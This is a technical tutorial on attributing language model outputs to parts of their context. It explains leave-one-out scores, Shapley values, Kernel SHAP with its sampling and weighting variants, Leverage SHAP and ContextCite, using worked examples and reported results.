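# Kernel SHAP, ContextCite and sampling-based Shapley estimators for attributing language model outputs

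## Scoring parts of a context by removing them

Context attribution is the task of tracing a language model's output back to the parts of its input that produced it. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words). Applications rarely give the model only a question. They put other text before the question, such as a news article, search results or a company's files, and the answer depends on both. This added text is called the context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks the documents in the context. A reader may want to know which sentence or document an answer came from to check a claim, find the passage that misled the model, or spot an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page.

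To test whether part of a context affected a model's answer, we can delete that part, run the model again, and record how probable the original answer still is. If the probability drops sharply, the deleted part mattered. But a context with many parts allows an enormous number of different deletions, each requiring a separate run, and the effect of deleting one part depends on which others remain. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite deal with this by fitting a linear model to a limited set of runs and using its coefficients as scores. Sampling-based Shapley estimators add parts one at a time in random order and average the change in the answer's probability that each part produces.

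### Causing a response and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports the output, from contributive attribution, which identifies a source that led the model to produce it. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind for the contributive kind. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to the context and gave the task its current name, context attribution.

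A source can cause a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the false statement, but the misread sentence is what an investigator needs to find. A document can also support a statement that it didn't cause. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have had the answer from training and attached a document that happened to agree, and the output would be the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked that causal effect.

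Asking a model where its answer came from is a poor substitute for intervening on the context, though its reply may still be right much of the time. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, had four models answer factual questions, then altered the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text already processed, before asking for the source. Changing or removing the document's part of the cache never changed the model's reply about the source. Copying in the question-and-answer part from another run with the same wording changed it in every eligible case, even though the document stayed the same. The reply can therefore change with no change in how the answer arose.

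Removing a source changes the output little if the source is irrelevant, but also if the model would have given the same answer from memory. Its score is near zero either way, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) deliberately created the second case by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity texts, then supplying passages from those texts as context. Three of the four methods they tested, including ContextCite, score passages by the response's log-probability, and these three gave lower scores after the fine-tuning. The rankings also changed. Across all four methods, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

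The problem also affects passages that the model uses. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) report in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that when memory and context were each enough to produce an answer, models drew on the context in 87.1% of cases. A model can use a passage when it is present and answer from memory when it is removed, in which case removing the passage has almost no effect on the answer. The resulting low score correctly measures what the passage contributed, and is misleading only if read as a measure of whether the passage supports the answer.

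### The value function

A source is a part of the context that receives one score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences as sources, while work on RAG tends to use whole documents. A source can also be a paragraph or a single word. A context ablation is a version of the context with some sources removed. If there are d sources, we can write an ablation as a vector of d ones and zeros, with a one for each source that stays. For example, with three sources A, B and C, the vector (1, 0, 1) represents the context that keeps A and C.

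The value function v(S) records how probable the original response is when only the sources in the set S remain. The response itself never changes. If the model wrote a fresh answer for each ablation, the answers would differ in wording and length, and nobody could say how much of the difference a given source accounted for. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, hold the response fixed for this reason, and so do Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, whose definition is the usual one. For a query Q and a response R made of tokens r₁, r₂, …, r_T:

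v(S) = log p(R | Q, S) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | Q, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The user first runs the model on the full context and stores its response. For each ablation, the user then feeds in the shortened context, the query and the stored response, and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the response tokens. The model predicts each token from the original earlier tokens rather than from newly generated ones, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Because the full response is already available, a single pass through the model is enough to compute the sum.

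The same method works for one sentence of a longer response. The sum then covers only that sentence's tokens, and everything the model wrote before it stays in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a side effect of this with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year is attributed to the context, but the age may not be, because the preceding sentence still supplies the year after the source is removed.

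Some methods replace the log-probability with the logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because a linear model can predict any number, whereas a probability lies between 0 and 1. A log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. The two scales nearly agree for an improbable response, where a log-probability of −5 corresponds to a logit of −4.99, but they diverge near certainty. When p goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the log-probability rises by less than 0.1 and the logit by 2.4, so a source that makes a likely answer nearly certain looks trivial on the log-probability scale and important on the logit scale. Both scales put any set of ablations in the same order, but the resulting scores can differ.

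Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source by deleting its tokens, and mention replacing them with a placeholder as an alternative. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. In their example, a context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", and deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids deletion and takes the log ratio of the response's probability with and without the information that a single prompt token carries.

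Merrick and Taly (2019) found in *The Explanation Game* that the choice can matter a great deal for models of tabular data. They took a hiring rule that recommends every man and no woman, applied it to a man who is also a good lifter, and computed exact Shapley values for sex and lifting under several conventions for a missing feature. One convention gave 0.05 to each feature, although the rule doesn't use lifting. Two others gave lifting 0, but one gave sex 0.10 and the other gave it 0.50. Because the values were exact, none of these differences came from sampling error. A removal score is always defined relative to a particular value function, so two methods are comparable only if they use the same one.

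### From the value function to a score

Take a source i and a set S of other sources. The marginal contribution of i to S is the change in v when i joins them:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A source has many marginal contributions, one for each set it could join, and a scoring rule has to boil them down to one number. The leave-one-out score keeps just one of them, the drop in v when source i alone disappears from the full context. With D for the set of all sources:

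LOOᵢ = v(D) − v(D \ {i})

Scoring ten documents by removing each in turn takes eleven runs, one for the full context and one for each removal. Scoring tokens this way takes thousands of runs, because there are thousands of tokens. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. If the model's response to partial removals is smooth in a sense they call stability, about √log(1/ε)/ε calls are enough to estimate every leave-one-out value to an error of order ε. Their algorithm needs derivatives of the model, so someone who can only read output probabilities cannot use it.

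The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over all the marginal contributions. Imagine that the sources enter an empty context one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of source i is the average change in v at the moment when i enters, taken over all d! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives an equivalent formula:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ D \ {i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

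The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S precede i. It gives each size of S the same total weight, 1/d, and divides that weight equally among the sets of that size. Weighting all sets equally, whatever their size, gives the Banzhaf value. Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted regression, which Kernel SHAP uses to estimate them.

Four axioms single the Shapley value out, in the sense that no other rule satisfies all of them:

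- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅), the total difference that the context makes. (Textbooks often set v(∅) to zero, which a language model does not oblige with, since even without a context the response has some probability.)
- Symmetry: two sources that make the same marginal contribution to every set of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a source that never changes v gets zero.
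- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Linearity, also known as additivity, is an axiom about adding value functions. It does not require two documents together to be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Nematov and colleagues misread it when they write that the axioms generally fail in RAG because the log-likelihood is not additive across documents. Shapley values computed exactly satisfy all four axioms for any v. Linearity is also useful in practice. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the Shapley values for the whole response are the sums of the values for the separate tokens. The logit of a response does not split up in this way.

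An exact calculation of Shapley values has to evaluate v on all 2^d subsets of the d sources, because every subset appears in the formula with a positive weight. That takes 1,024 runs for ten documents and over a million for twenty. The news articles in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests average 32 sentences, which gives about four billion subsets if each sentence is a source, and their Wikipedia articles average 166 sentences. Exact Shapley values are therefore impractical beyond a dozen or so sources, and a user has to estimate them from n ablated contexts, with n far below 2^d.

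### Three sources, worked through

A small invented case makes the definitions concrete. The context has three sources, and the log-probability of the original response is:

| Sources kept | v |
|---|---|
| none | −10 |
| A | −6 |
| B | −8 |
| C | −10 |
| A, B | −5 |
| A, C | −6 |
| B, C | −8 |
| A, B, C | −5 |

The full context raises the log-probability by 5, which multiplies the probability of the response by about 148. Adding C has no effect, whether or not A or B is present. A alone raises the log-probability by 4 and B alone raises it by 2, but together they raise it by 5 instead of 6 because their effects overlap by 1. This could happen if A and B were sentences that both mentioned the same date and each added something else.

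Three sources can enter in six orders. Each row below lists the change in v at the moment when each source enters.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 5, as the efficiency property requires. The full context has a value of −5. The value falls to −8 without A and to −6 without B, and stays at −5 without C, so the leave-one-out scores are 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 4.

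The missing unit is the overlap between A and B. When either one is removed, the other still supplies what they share, so neither leave-one-out score includes the shared unit. In the random orders, whichever is added first gets credit for the shared unit. Each is added first half the time, so each gets half a unit on top of its leave-one-out score.

### Judging the scores

Researchers have no ground truth for a sentence's importance, so they judge attribution scores indirectly, mainly with three measures. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

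One way to test an estimator is to measure how closely its scores match exact Shapley values, which are treated as the right answer. Nematov and colleagues do this with 100 questions from each of two datasets and ten documents per question, few enough to run all 1,024 subsets. They compare the rankings by correlation and by Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of documents the two rankings put in the same order. They also count how many of the top one, three or five documents match. This is the natural test for a Shapley estimator, but it works only for small d and doesn't show whether Shapley values are the right target.

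The top-k log-probability drop starts from the scores. Remove the k highest-scoring sources together and see how far the log-probability of the response falls:

v(D) − v(D without the top k)

A larger drop when the top k sources are removed means the method found sources that mattered more. For k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores, because those scores are the drops being measured. The scores of sources below the top k don't affect the result.

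The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of random ablations. It is the Spearman rank correlation, across a set of ablations, between the summed scores of the sources each ablation keeps and the measured probability of the response. Because the LDS uses only ranks, probabilities, log-probabilities and logits all give the same result. Uniformly random ablations remove about half of the sources, so the LDS tests predictions far from the full context, where leave-one-out takes no measurements. It doesn't require exact Shapley values and works for contexts of any length. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users hold back a few ablations to compute the LDS for a single response.

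None of this matters in the game with A, B and C. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores rank the sources identically, so both methods remove the same ones first, and both order all eight subsets correctly. A second invented context gives a different result. Let X and X′ be two copies of the same sentence. Including either one raises the log-probability by 4, and including the other as well adds nothing. A third source, Y, always adds 1.

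| | Exact Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for X, X′, Y | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Top-1 drop | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 drop | 4 | 1 |
| LDS over all eight subsets | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Leave-one-out does best on the top-k drop when k is 1, but much worse than the other methods when k is 2. Exact Shapley values are perfect by the first measure, but they come last on the top-1 drop and score below 1 on the LDS, because no set of three scores can show that the second copy adds nothing when the first is present.

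Real documents show the same tension. Nematov and colleagues searched exhaustively for the pair of documents whose joint removal hurt the response most. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, exact Shapley values identified 73% to 80% of that pair on average, depending on the model. Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out scoring. With Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, AttriBoT had the larger top-1 drop (99.8 against 61.7), while ContextCite had the slightly higher LDS (0.96 against 0.94). With LLaMA3-8B, ContextCite scored higher on both measures. Exact leave-one-out scores could not have lost the top-1 comparison, so AttriBoT's lower top-1 drop with LLaMA3-8B must be due to its approximation or some detail of the set-up.

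The top-k drop and the LDS share a weakness with removal itself, since both treat the change in probability as ground truth. If the model can answer from memory, neither metric penalizes a method that gives the supporting passage a score of zero. Trinh and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the top-ranked passages suffice for a correct answer and whether removing them leads to a wrong one. When they combined this test with the stability of the ranking under fine-tuning, a different method ranked first on both Qwen models.

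## How Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from a weighted regression

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by regression instead of averaging marginal contributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method to explain the predictions of any machine-learning model. Much of the research on it uses tabular data and attributes predictions to columns such as age or income, but the mathematics is the same when the sources are sentences or documents.

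### The Shapley kernel

Let a linear surrogate model predict v(S) as

β₀ + Σ over i in S of βᵢ

so that source i adds βᵢ whenever the context includes it. Suppose for now that v is known for all 2^d subsets. Choose the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, where a subset of size s has the weight

μ(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. These weights are the Shapley kernel. When s is 0 or d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match v exactly for the empty context and the full one. That sets β₀ to v(∅) and forces the other coefficients to add up to v(D) − v(∅), as the efficiency axiom requires. Charnes, Golany and colleagues showed in 1988 that the coefficients of this fit are the Shapley values. Software can't store an infinite weight, so Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in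 *shapr*, a paper on an R package for Shapley values, suggest a large constant such as a million.

This works for any v, even one that is far from linear. Musco and Witter (2024) give a short proof in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. In a least-squares regression, each coefficient is a sum of the measured outcomes, each times a multiplier. The multipliers depend on which sources each subset contains and on the weights, but not on the outcomes. They are simple here because the Shapley kernel treats all sources alike and all pairs of sources alike. With w(s) = μ(s) / (d − 1), a subset of size s has the multiplier (d − s) × w(s) in the sum for βᵢ if it contains i, and −s × w(s) if it doesn't.

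Now take a set S of size s without i, and the set S ∪ {i}, which has size s + 1. Their multipliers are equal and opposite:

−s! (d − s − 1)! / d! for S, and +s! (d − s − 1)! / d! for S ∪ {i}

The two terms add up to the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), multiplied by the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S precede i. Summing these products over all S gives the Shapley value, and the endpoint constraints supply the terms for the empty and full contexts. The proof holds for any v.

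The surrogate's coefficients can therefore equal the Shapley values exactly even when it predicts v badly. In the game with A, B and C, the Shapley values are 3.5, 1.5 and 0, and the empty context has a value of −10. When only A is present, the surrogate predicts −10 + 3.5 = −6.5, but the measured value is −6. Its predictions are off by 0.5 for four of the eight subsets because a sum of separate effects can't represent the overlap between A and B.

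### Drawing the subsets

Kernel SHAP solves this regression on a sample of the subsets instead of all 2^d:

1. Run the model on the full context and on the empty one to get v(D) and v(∅).
2. Draw a size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1 / (s(d − s)), then pick s sources at random to keep.
3. Run the model on the resulting context, record v, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
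4. Fit the linear model to the recorded values, subject to the two endpoint constraints.

The probabilities in step 2 are the Shapley kernel's total weight on each size. Because the sample already follows the kernel, the regression in step 4 gives every draw equal weight.

This way of sampling favours very small and very large contexts. For ten sources, the samples are distributed like this:

| Sources kept | Number of subsets | Share under uniform sampling | Share under Kernel SHAP |
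|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 2% | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 23% | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 25% | 7% |

With ten sources, a given subset of size 1 is 70 times as likely to be sampled as a given subset of size 5. Subsets of size 1 show what each source does alone, and subsets of size 9 show what happens when one source is missing. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight, so the few subsets at the extremes each get a large weight. With 32 sources, only 64 of the roughly four billion subsets have size 1 or 31, but they still make up about 26% of the samples.

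### Solving the regression

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the solution in closed form. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the ablation vectors of the n sampled contexts, written as columns, and define

A = (1/n) Σₖ zₖ zₖᵀ

b = (1/n) Σₖ zₖ (v(zₖ) − v(∅))

Each entry of the matrix A is the share of sampled contexts that keep a given pair of sources, and its diagonal holds the share that keep each single source. Entry i of b is the rise in v over the empty context, averaged over all n samples, with samples that lack source i counted as zero. With **1** for a column of ones, the estimated Shapley values are

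β = A⁻¹ ( b − **1** × [ **1**ᵀA⁻¹b − (v(D) − v(∅)) ] / [ **1**ᵀA⁻¹**1** ] )

Here A⁻¹b is the ordinary least-squares solution with the intercept fixed at v(∅) and no constraint on the total. The bracket in the numerator is the amount by which this solution misses the required total, and the rest of the formula spreads the correction over the sources in the way that worsens the fit least.

Suppose the four sampled contexts in the three-source game are {A}, {B, C}, {B} and {A, C}. Each source appears in two of the four, so the diagonal entries of the matrix A are ½. Sources A and B never appear together, so their entry is 0. A and C appear together once, as do B and C, so those entries are ¼. The vector b is (2, 1, 1.5). Ordinary least squares gives scores of 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 6, or 1 more than the full context's total effect of 5. The correction subtracts ½ from the scores of A and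 B, giving 3.5, 1.5 and 0. These are the exact Shapley values, and computing them took six runs instead of eight.

A cruder correction gives every source an equal share of the discrepancy. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, apply it to the outputs of a neural network trained to estimate Shapley values directly, and they prove that it always moves the estimates closer to the true values. In the example, it changes 4, 2 and 0 to 3.67, 1.67 and −0.33. These estimates are closer overall, but C now has a nonzero score although it has no effect.

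### Pairing each subset with its complement

The four contexts in the example form two complementary pairs: A with BC, and B with AC. Each pair gives two measurements of the same quantity, the total score of the sources in S:

- what S adds to an empty context, v(S) − v(∅);
- what the full context loses without S, v(D) − v(D \ S).

Least squares averages the two measurements, giving 3.5 for A (the average of 4 and 3) and 1.5 for B (the average of 2 and 1). These add up to the total, so C receives 0. Averaging splits what A and B share equally between them, as the Shapley value does.

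Four contexts with fewer complementary pairs give worse estimates. For example, contexts that keep A, B, AB and AC include only one such pair, B and AC, and the fit gives 3.8, 1.4 and −0.2.

Pairing gives exact answers here because no interaction involves more than two sources. A different response might need all three sources, so that v rises by 6 when they are all present and otherwise stays the same. Each source then has a Shapley value of 2, but the same two pairs give 3, 3 and 0. The regression returns 2, 2 and 2 only after the pair C and AB is added.

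Covert and Lee proposed this pairing as a general rule, so that whenever the method draws a subset, it also runs the complement. They analyse its effect on an unbiased variant of Kernel SHAP, which is easier to study. In that variant, pairing never makes any single entry of b noisier for the same number of model runs, whatever the value function. The scores combine several entries of b, so a guarantee for the scores needs a further condition on v, which not every v meets. Covert and Lee have no such proof for standard Kernel SHAP, but in tests on four tabular datasets, the unpaired version needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same error, and about nine times as many on average.

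With paired sampling, each pair of runs contributes one equation for the scores, and the constraint on their total contributes another. A unique solution for d sources therefore takes at least d − 1 pairs, or 2d runs including the two endpoints. For an article of 32 sentences, the minimum is 64 runs, which leaves none to average out errors.

To decide when to stop, a user can estimate how much the scores would vary from one sample to another. Covert and Lee split the sample into small batches, fit each one separately, and measure how much the results differ. The variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so multiplying the variance between batches of m samples by m/n estimates the variance for all n samples. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The user can also use this estimate to predict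 how many more runs are needed.

### What the shap package does

Most users run Kernel SHAP through shap, Lundberg and Lee's Python library, which includes some subsets deterministically and samples the rest. Olsen and Jullum (2024) examined version 0.46.0 in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*. The package starts with the subsets of size 1 and d − 1 and checks whether the budget is large enough that random draws would be expected to hit each of them at least once. If so, it includes them all with their exact kernel weights. It then applies the same test to sizes 2 and d − 2 with the remaining budget, and continues inwards until a size fails the test. It uses the rest of the budget for random subsets of the remaining sizes, along with their complements.

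With ten sources and a budget of 100 subsets, the package includes all 20 subsets of sizes 1 and 9, which requires a budget above 51. Including all subsets of sizes 2 and 8 as well requires a budget of 268, so the package draws the other 80 subsets at random from sizes 2 to 8 and divides the remaining 61% of the weight among them. In Olsen and Jullum's simulation with ten features, the error dropped sharply at 268, and they suggest setting the budget slightly above such a threshold. With 32 sources, including all subsets of sizes 1 and 31 requires a budget of about 250, so on a smaller budget the package samples even the single-source subsets at random.

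Olsen and Jullum also found that, when d is even, the package doesn't pair the subsets that contain exactly half of the sources, whose complements are the same size. They could not tell whether this was deliberate. Pairing these subsets clearly improved accuracy in their simulations.

Covert and Lee note that the package can also add a LASSO penalty to the regression. The penalty grows with the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the fit sets a source's coefficient to zero unless the source improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. This makes it possible to fit the regression with fewer runs than sources, but a source with a small but nonzero Shapley value may get a score of zero.

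### Corrected weights and sampling without replacement

Random draws can pick the same subset more than once. A repeat needs no extra model run if the user has stored the first result, but in standard Kernel SHAP a subset drawn three times gets three times the weight of one drawn once. Two subsets of the same size can therefore get different weights by chance, although the exact regression weights them equally.

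Restoring the kernel weights for the subsets in the sample would seem to solve this, but Olsen and Jullum found that it performs poorly unless the sample contains nearly all subsets. The draws already favour the extreme sizes, so applying the kernel again counts that preference twice. Their correction replaces the number of times a subset came up with the number to be expected, given that it came up at all. For a subset with probability p per draw, after L draws, the corrected weight is proportional to

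p / (1 − (1 − p)^L)

With ten sources and 100 unpaired draws, a subset of size 1 has 70 times the kernel weight of a subset of size 5, but only about 2.2 times the weight after the correction. The ratio shrinks because almost every subset of size 1 is in the sample and represents only itself, while each sampled subset of size 5 represents many that were not drawn.

Olsen and Jullum tested the correction on two simulated problems, with 10 and 20 features, and on a model that predicts the quality of red wine from 11 chemical measurements. Their best version combined corrected weights and consistent pairing with the enumeration used in shap. To reach the same accuracy, it needed 5% to 50% fewer subsets than the shap procedure and 50% to 95% fewer than unpaired Kernel SHAP. On the wine data, where a typical Shapley value was about 0.04, it still needed about 800 of the 2,048 subsets to bring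 the average error down to 0.003. For three wines picked arbitrarily, the scores were already close to exact after 100 to 200 subsets.

Another option is never to draw a subset twice. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, calculates the average number of subsets of each size in a weighted draw without replacement, then picks that many at random from each size. The regression weights each subset by its kernel weight divided by its chance of selection. With ten sources there are 45 subsets of size 2, so if the sample contains 15 of them, each one's kernel weight is multiplied by three. In two simulations on life-expectancy data, this was about as accurate as the corrected weights in the shapr package. Its main advantage is that survey-statistics methods for estimating uncertainty apply directly, and they give zero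 once the sample includes every subset.

### Leverage SHAP

The exact regression needs the Shapley kernel's weights, but the sampling probabilities don't have to follow them as long as the fit corrects for the difference. Musco and Witter describe Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities as a heuristic and replace them with ones based on leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single observation can influence a regression.

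Calculating leverage scores for 2^d subsets would normally be out of the question, but here they have a simple formula. The constraint on the total drops out if we subtract from each ablation vector its own average, s/d. The squared length of the resulting vector is s(d − s)/d, and the leverage score is d × w(s) times that:

d × w(s) × s(d − s)/d = 1 / C(d, s)

Sampling in proportion to these scores means drawing a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then drawing a random subset of that size. With ten sources, sizes 1 and 9 together make up 22% of the samples instead of 39%, and size 5 makes up 11% instead of 7%. The regression then weights each sampled subset in proportion to 1/(s(d − s)) to restore the Shapley kernel. The full method, Leverage SHAP, also pairs each subset with its complement and samples without replacement, including every subset of a given size when the budget is large enough.

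Its accuracy guarantee concerns the fit first. Write E(β) for the weighted squared error of the surrogate with coefficients β over all subsets, and φ for the exact Shapley values, which make E as small as the constraints allow. With an expected number of runs on the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

the estimate φ̃ satisfies E(φ̃) ≤ (1 + ε) E(φ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For fixed ε and δ, the number of runs grows only slightly faster than the number of sources. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it says how the cost grows but doesn't give a budget for a particular context. When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee for a finite sample. They note that Chen and colleagues proved one in 2025.

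A fit that is nearly as good as possible doesn't ensure accurate scores. Musco and Witter bound the error in the scores by

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

where γ compares the part of v that the best linear fit misses with the part that it captures, after setting aside an equal split of the total. If v is exactly additive, γ is zero and the estimate is exact. In the game with A, B and C, where only A and B overlap, γ is about 0.08. On four small tabular datasets, the median ranged from 0.14 to 0.40.

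For their main experiments, Musco and Witter trained tree-based models on eight tabular datasets, because exact Shapley values are cheap to compute for trees. With ten runs per feature, the median squared error, relative to the squared size of the true values, was as follows on three of them:

| Method | Adult | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
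| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | 0.018 |
| Kernel SHAP in the shap package | 0.0049 | 0.0041 | 0.016 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0092 |

Pairing matters more than the choice of sampling probabilities. On the Communities data, pairing cuts Kernel SHAP's error by a factor of five, and switching from paired Kernel SHAP to Leverage SHAP cuts it by a further factor of about two. On Adult, which has 12 features, the shap package does worse than simple paired sampling. This may be partly because the package leaves subsets of size 6 unpaired, since it also does worse on the datasets with 8 and 10 features.

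Leverage SHAP had on average half the error of the shap package across all datasets and budgets, excluding cases where both methods could run every subset. Its error averaged about 25% of the package's on the datasets with up to 12 features, where a moderate budget covers many of the subsets, but about 65% on the four larger datasets. A context of several dozen sentences is closer in size to those four. In a separate test on artificial value functions, Musco and Witter increased γ directly, and the errors of Kernel SHAP, the shap version and Leverage SHAP all grew.

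## How ContextCite fits a sparse linear model

Like Kernel SHAP, ContextCite fits a linear model to a sample of ablated contexts. Kernel SHAP is designed to produce coefficients that equal the Shapley values, even if the linear model predicts badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead wanted a linear model whose output is close to the measured probability of the original response for any choice of sentences to keep. They then use its coefficients as scores. Because they weren't trying to recover Shapley values, they could drop the kernel weights and endpoint constraints, and add a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero.

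### The algorithm

1. Split the context into sentences with a standard tokenizer. These are the d sources.
2. For each of n ablations, toss a fair coin for every source and keep the ones that come up heads. This makes all 2^d subsets equally likely.
3. Run the model on each ablated context together with the query and the stored response. Record the probability of the response and convert it to a logit.
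4. Fit a linear model to the n ablation vectors and their logits, using LASSO with a penalty of 0.01.
5. Report the coefficients as the scores of the sources and discard the intercept.

Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found 32 ablations sufficient in their experiments, and put the computation at 32 times that of generating the response. This is probably an overestimate, because an ablated context has half the sentences on average and the model processes the stored response in one pass instead of generating it token by token. The runs are independent, so they can all be done in parallel.

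The same runs can be used to attribute every statement in the response, because each run yields a probability for every response token. A user who stores these values can attribute each sentence of a three-sentence summary with 32 runs in total instead of 96, repeating only the LASSO fit for each sentence. In the software package that Cohen-Wang and colleagues released, the user selects a phrase by its start and end positions. In their example, the user attributes only the phrase "the WMT 2014 English-to-German translation task" from an answer about the hardware used in a machine-learning paper.

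### LIME and datamodels

Little in this method is new, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a classifier's prediction by removing features from the input, recording the classifier's output and fitting a sparse linear model. It gives more weight to ablations closer to the original input, so the linear model is a local approximation of the classifier. Kernel SHAP is LIME with weights given by the Shapley kernel, and ContextCite is roughly LIME with equal weights.

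Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, apply the same idea to training data. Each ablation leaves out part of the training set, and a linear surrogate predicts what a model trained on the rest outputs for one test example. Datamodels always leave out the same fraction of the examples, while ContextCite varies the number of sources it removes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the two estimation methods.

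Because ContextCite weights all subsets of sentences equally, its sample contains almost no ablations that resemble the full context from which the model wrote its answer. With 98 sentences, more than 95% of the ablations keep between 39 and 59 of them. Each coefficient therefore describes a sentence's effect when about half of the other sentences are missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend equal weighting on empirical grounds. They fitted surrogates to 256 ablations for random examples from three datasets, plotted predicted logits against measured ones, and judged the linear model broadly faithful.

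### Why fewer runs than sources can be enough

Ordinary least squares needs at least d + 1 runs to determine d coefficients and an intercept. The Wikipedia articles in Natural Questions average 103 sentences. With one coefficient per sentence, an article of that length would need at least 104 runs, and more to average out errors. LASSO can work with fewer runs if most of the coefficients are zero.

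Suppose exactly one of eight sentences matters, and the response is probable when that sentence is present and improbable when it isn't. Three runs can find it. A sentence can be kept or removed in each run, which gives eight possible patterns, such as kept, removed, kept, so each sentence can have a different one. The response is then probable only in the runs that keep the sentence that matters, and this pattern identifies it. Sixteen sentences take four runs and 1,024 take ten, because each run rules out half of the remaining candidates.

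Random ablations are a less efficient way to find the sentences that matter. An irrelevant sentence will correlate somewhat with the response by chance, and over n runs the largest of d such correlations is about √(2 log d / n). If k sentences matter equally, each has a correlation of about 1/√k with the response. The k sentences stand out from the irrelevant ones when n exceeds roughly 2k log d.

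Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a proven version of this for LASSO from Wainwright's textbook on high-dimensional statistics. On the order of k log d runs are enough when k of the d sources have a nonzero effect. The result applies here because the coin tosses in step 2 remove each source independently of the others. For a fixed k, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the number of runs. The formula leaves out a constant factor and assumes a linear relationship plus noise. Here, the noise comes from interactions between sentences, which make the relationship nonlinear.

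Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how small k is in practice, using 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarize, and Natural Questions. For each sentence that Llama-3-8B wrote, they removed the context's sentences one at a time and called a context sentence relevant if removing it changed the written sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. The 95th percentile was 11 relevant sentences for CNN DailyMail and 6 for Natural Questions.

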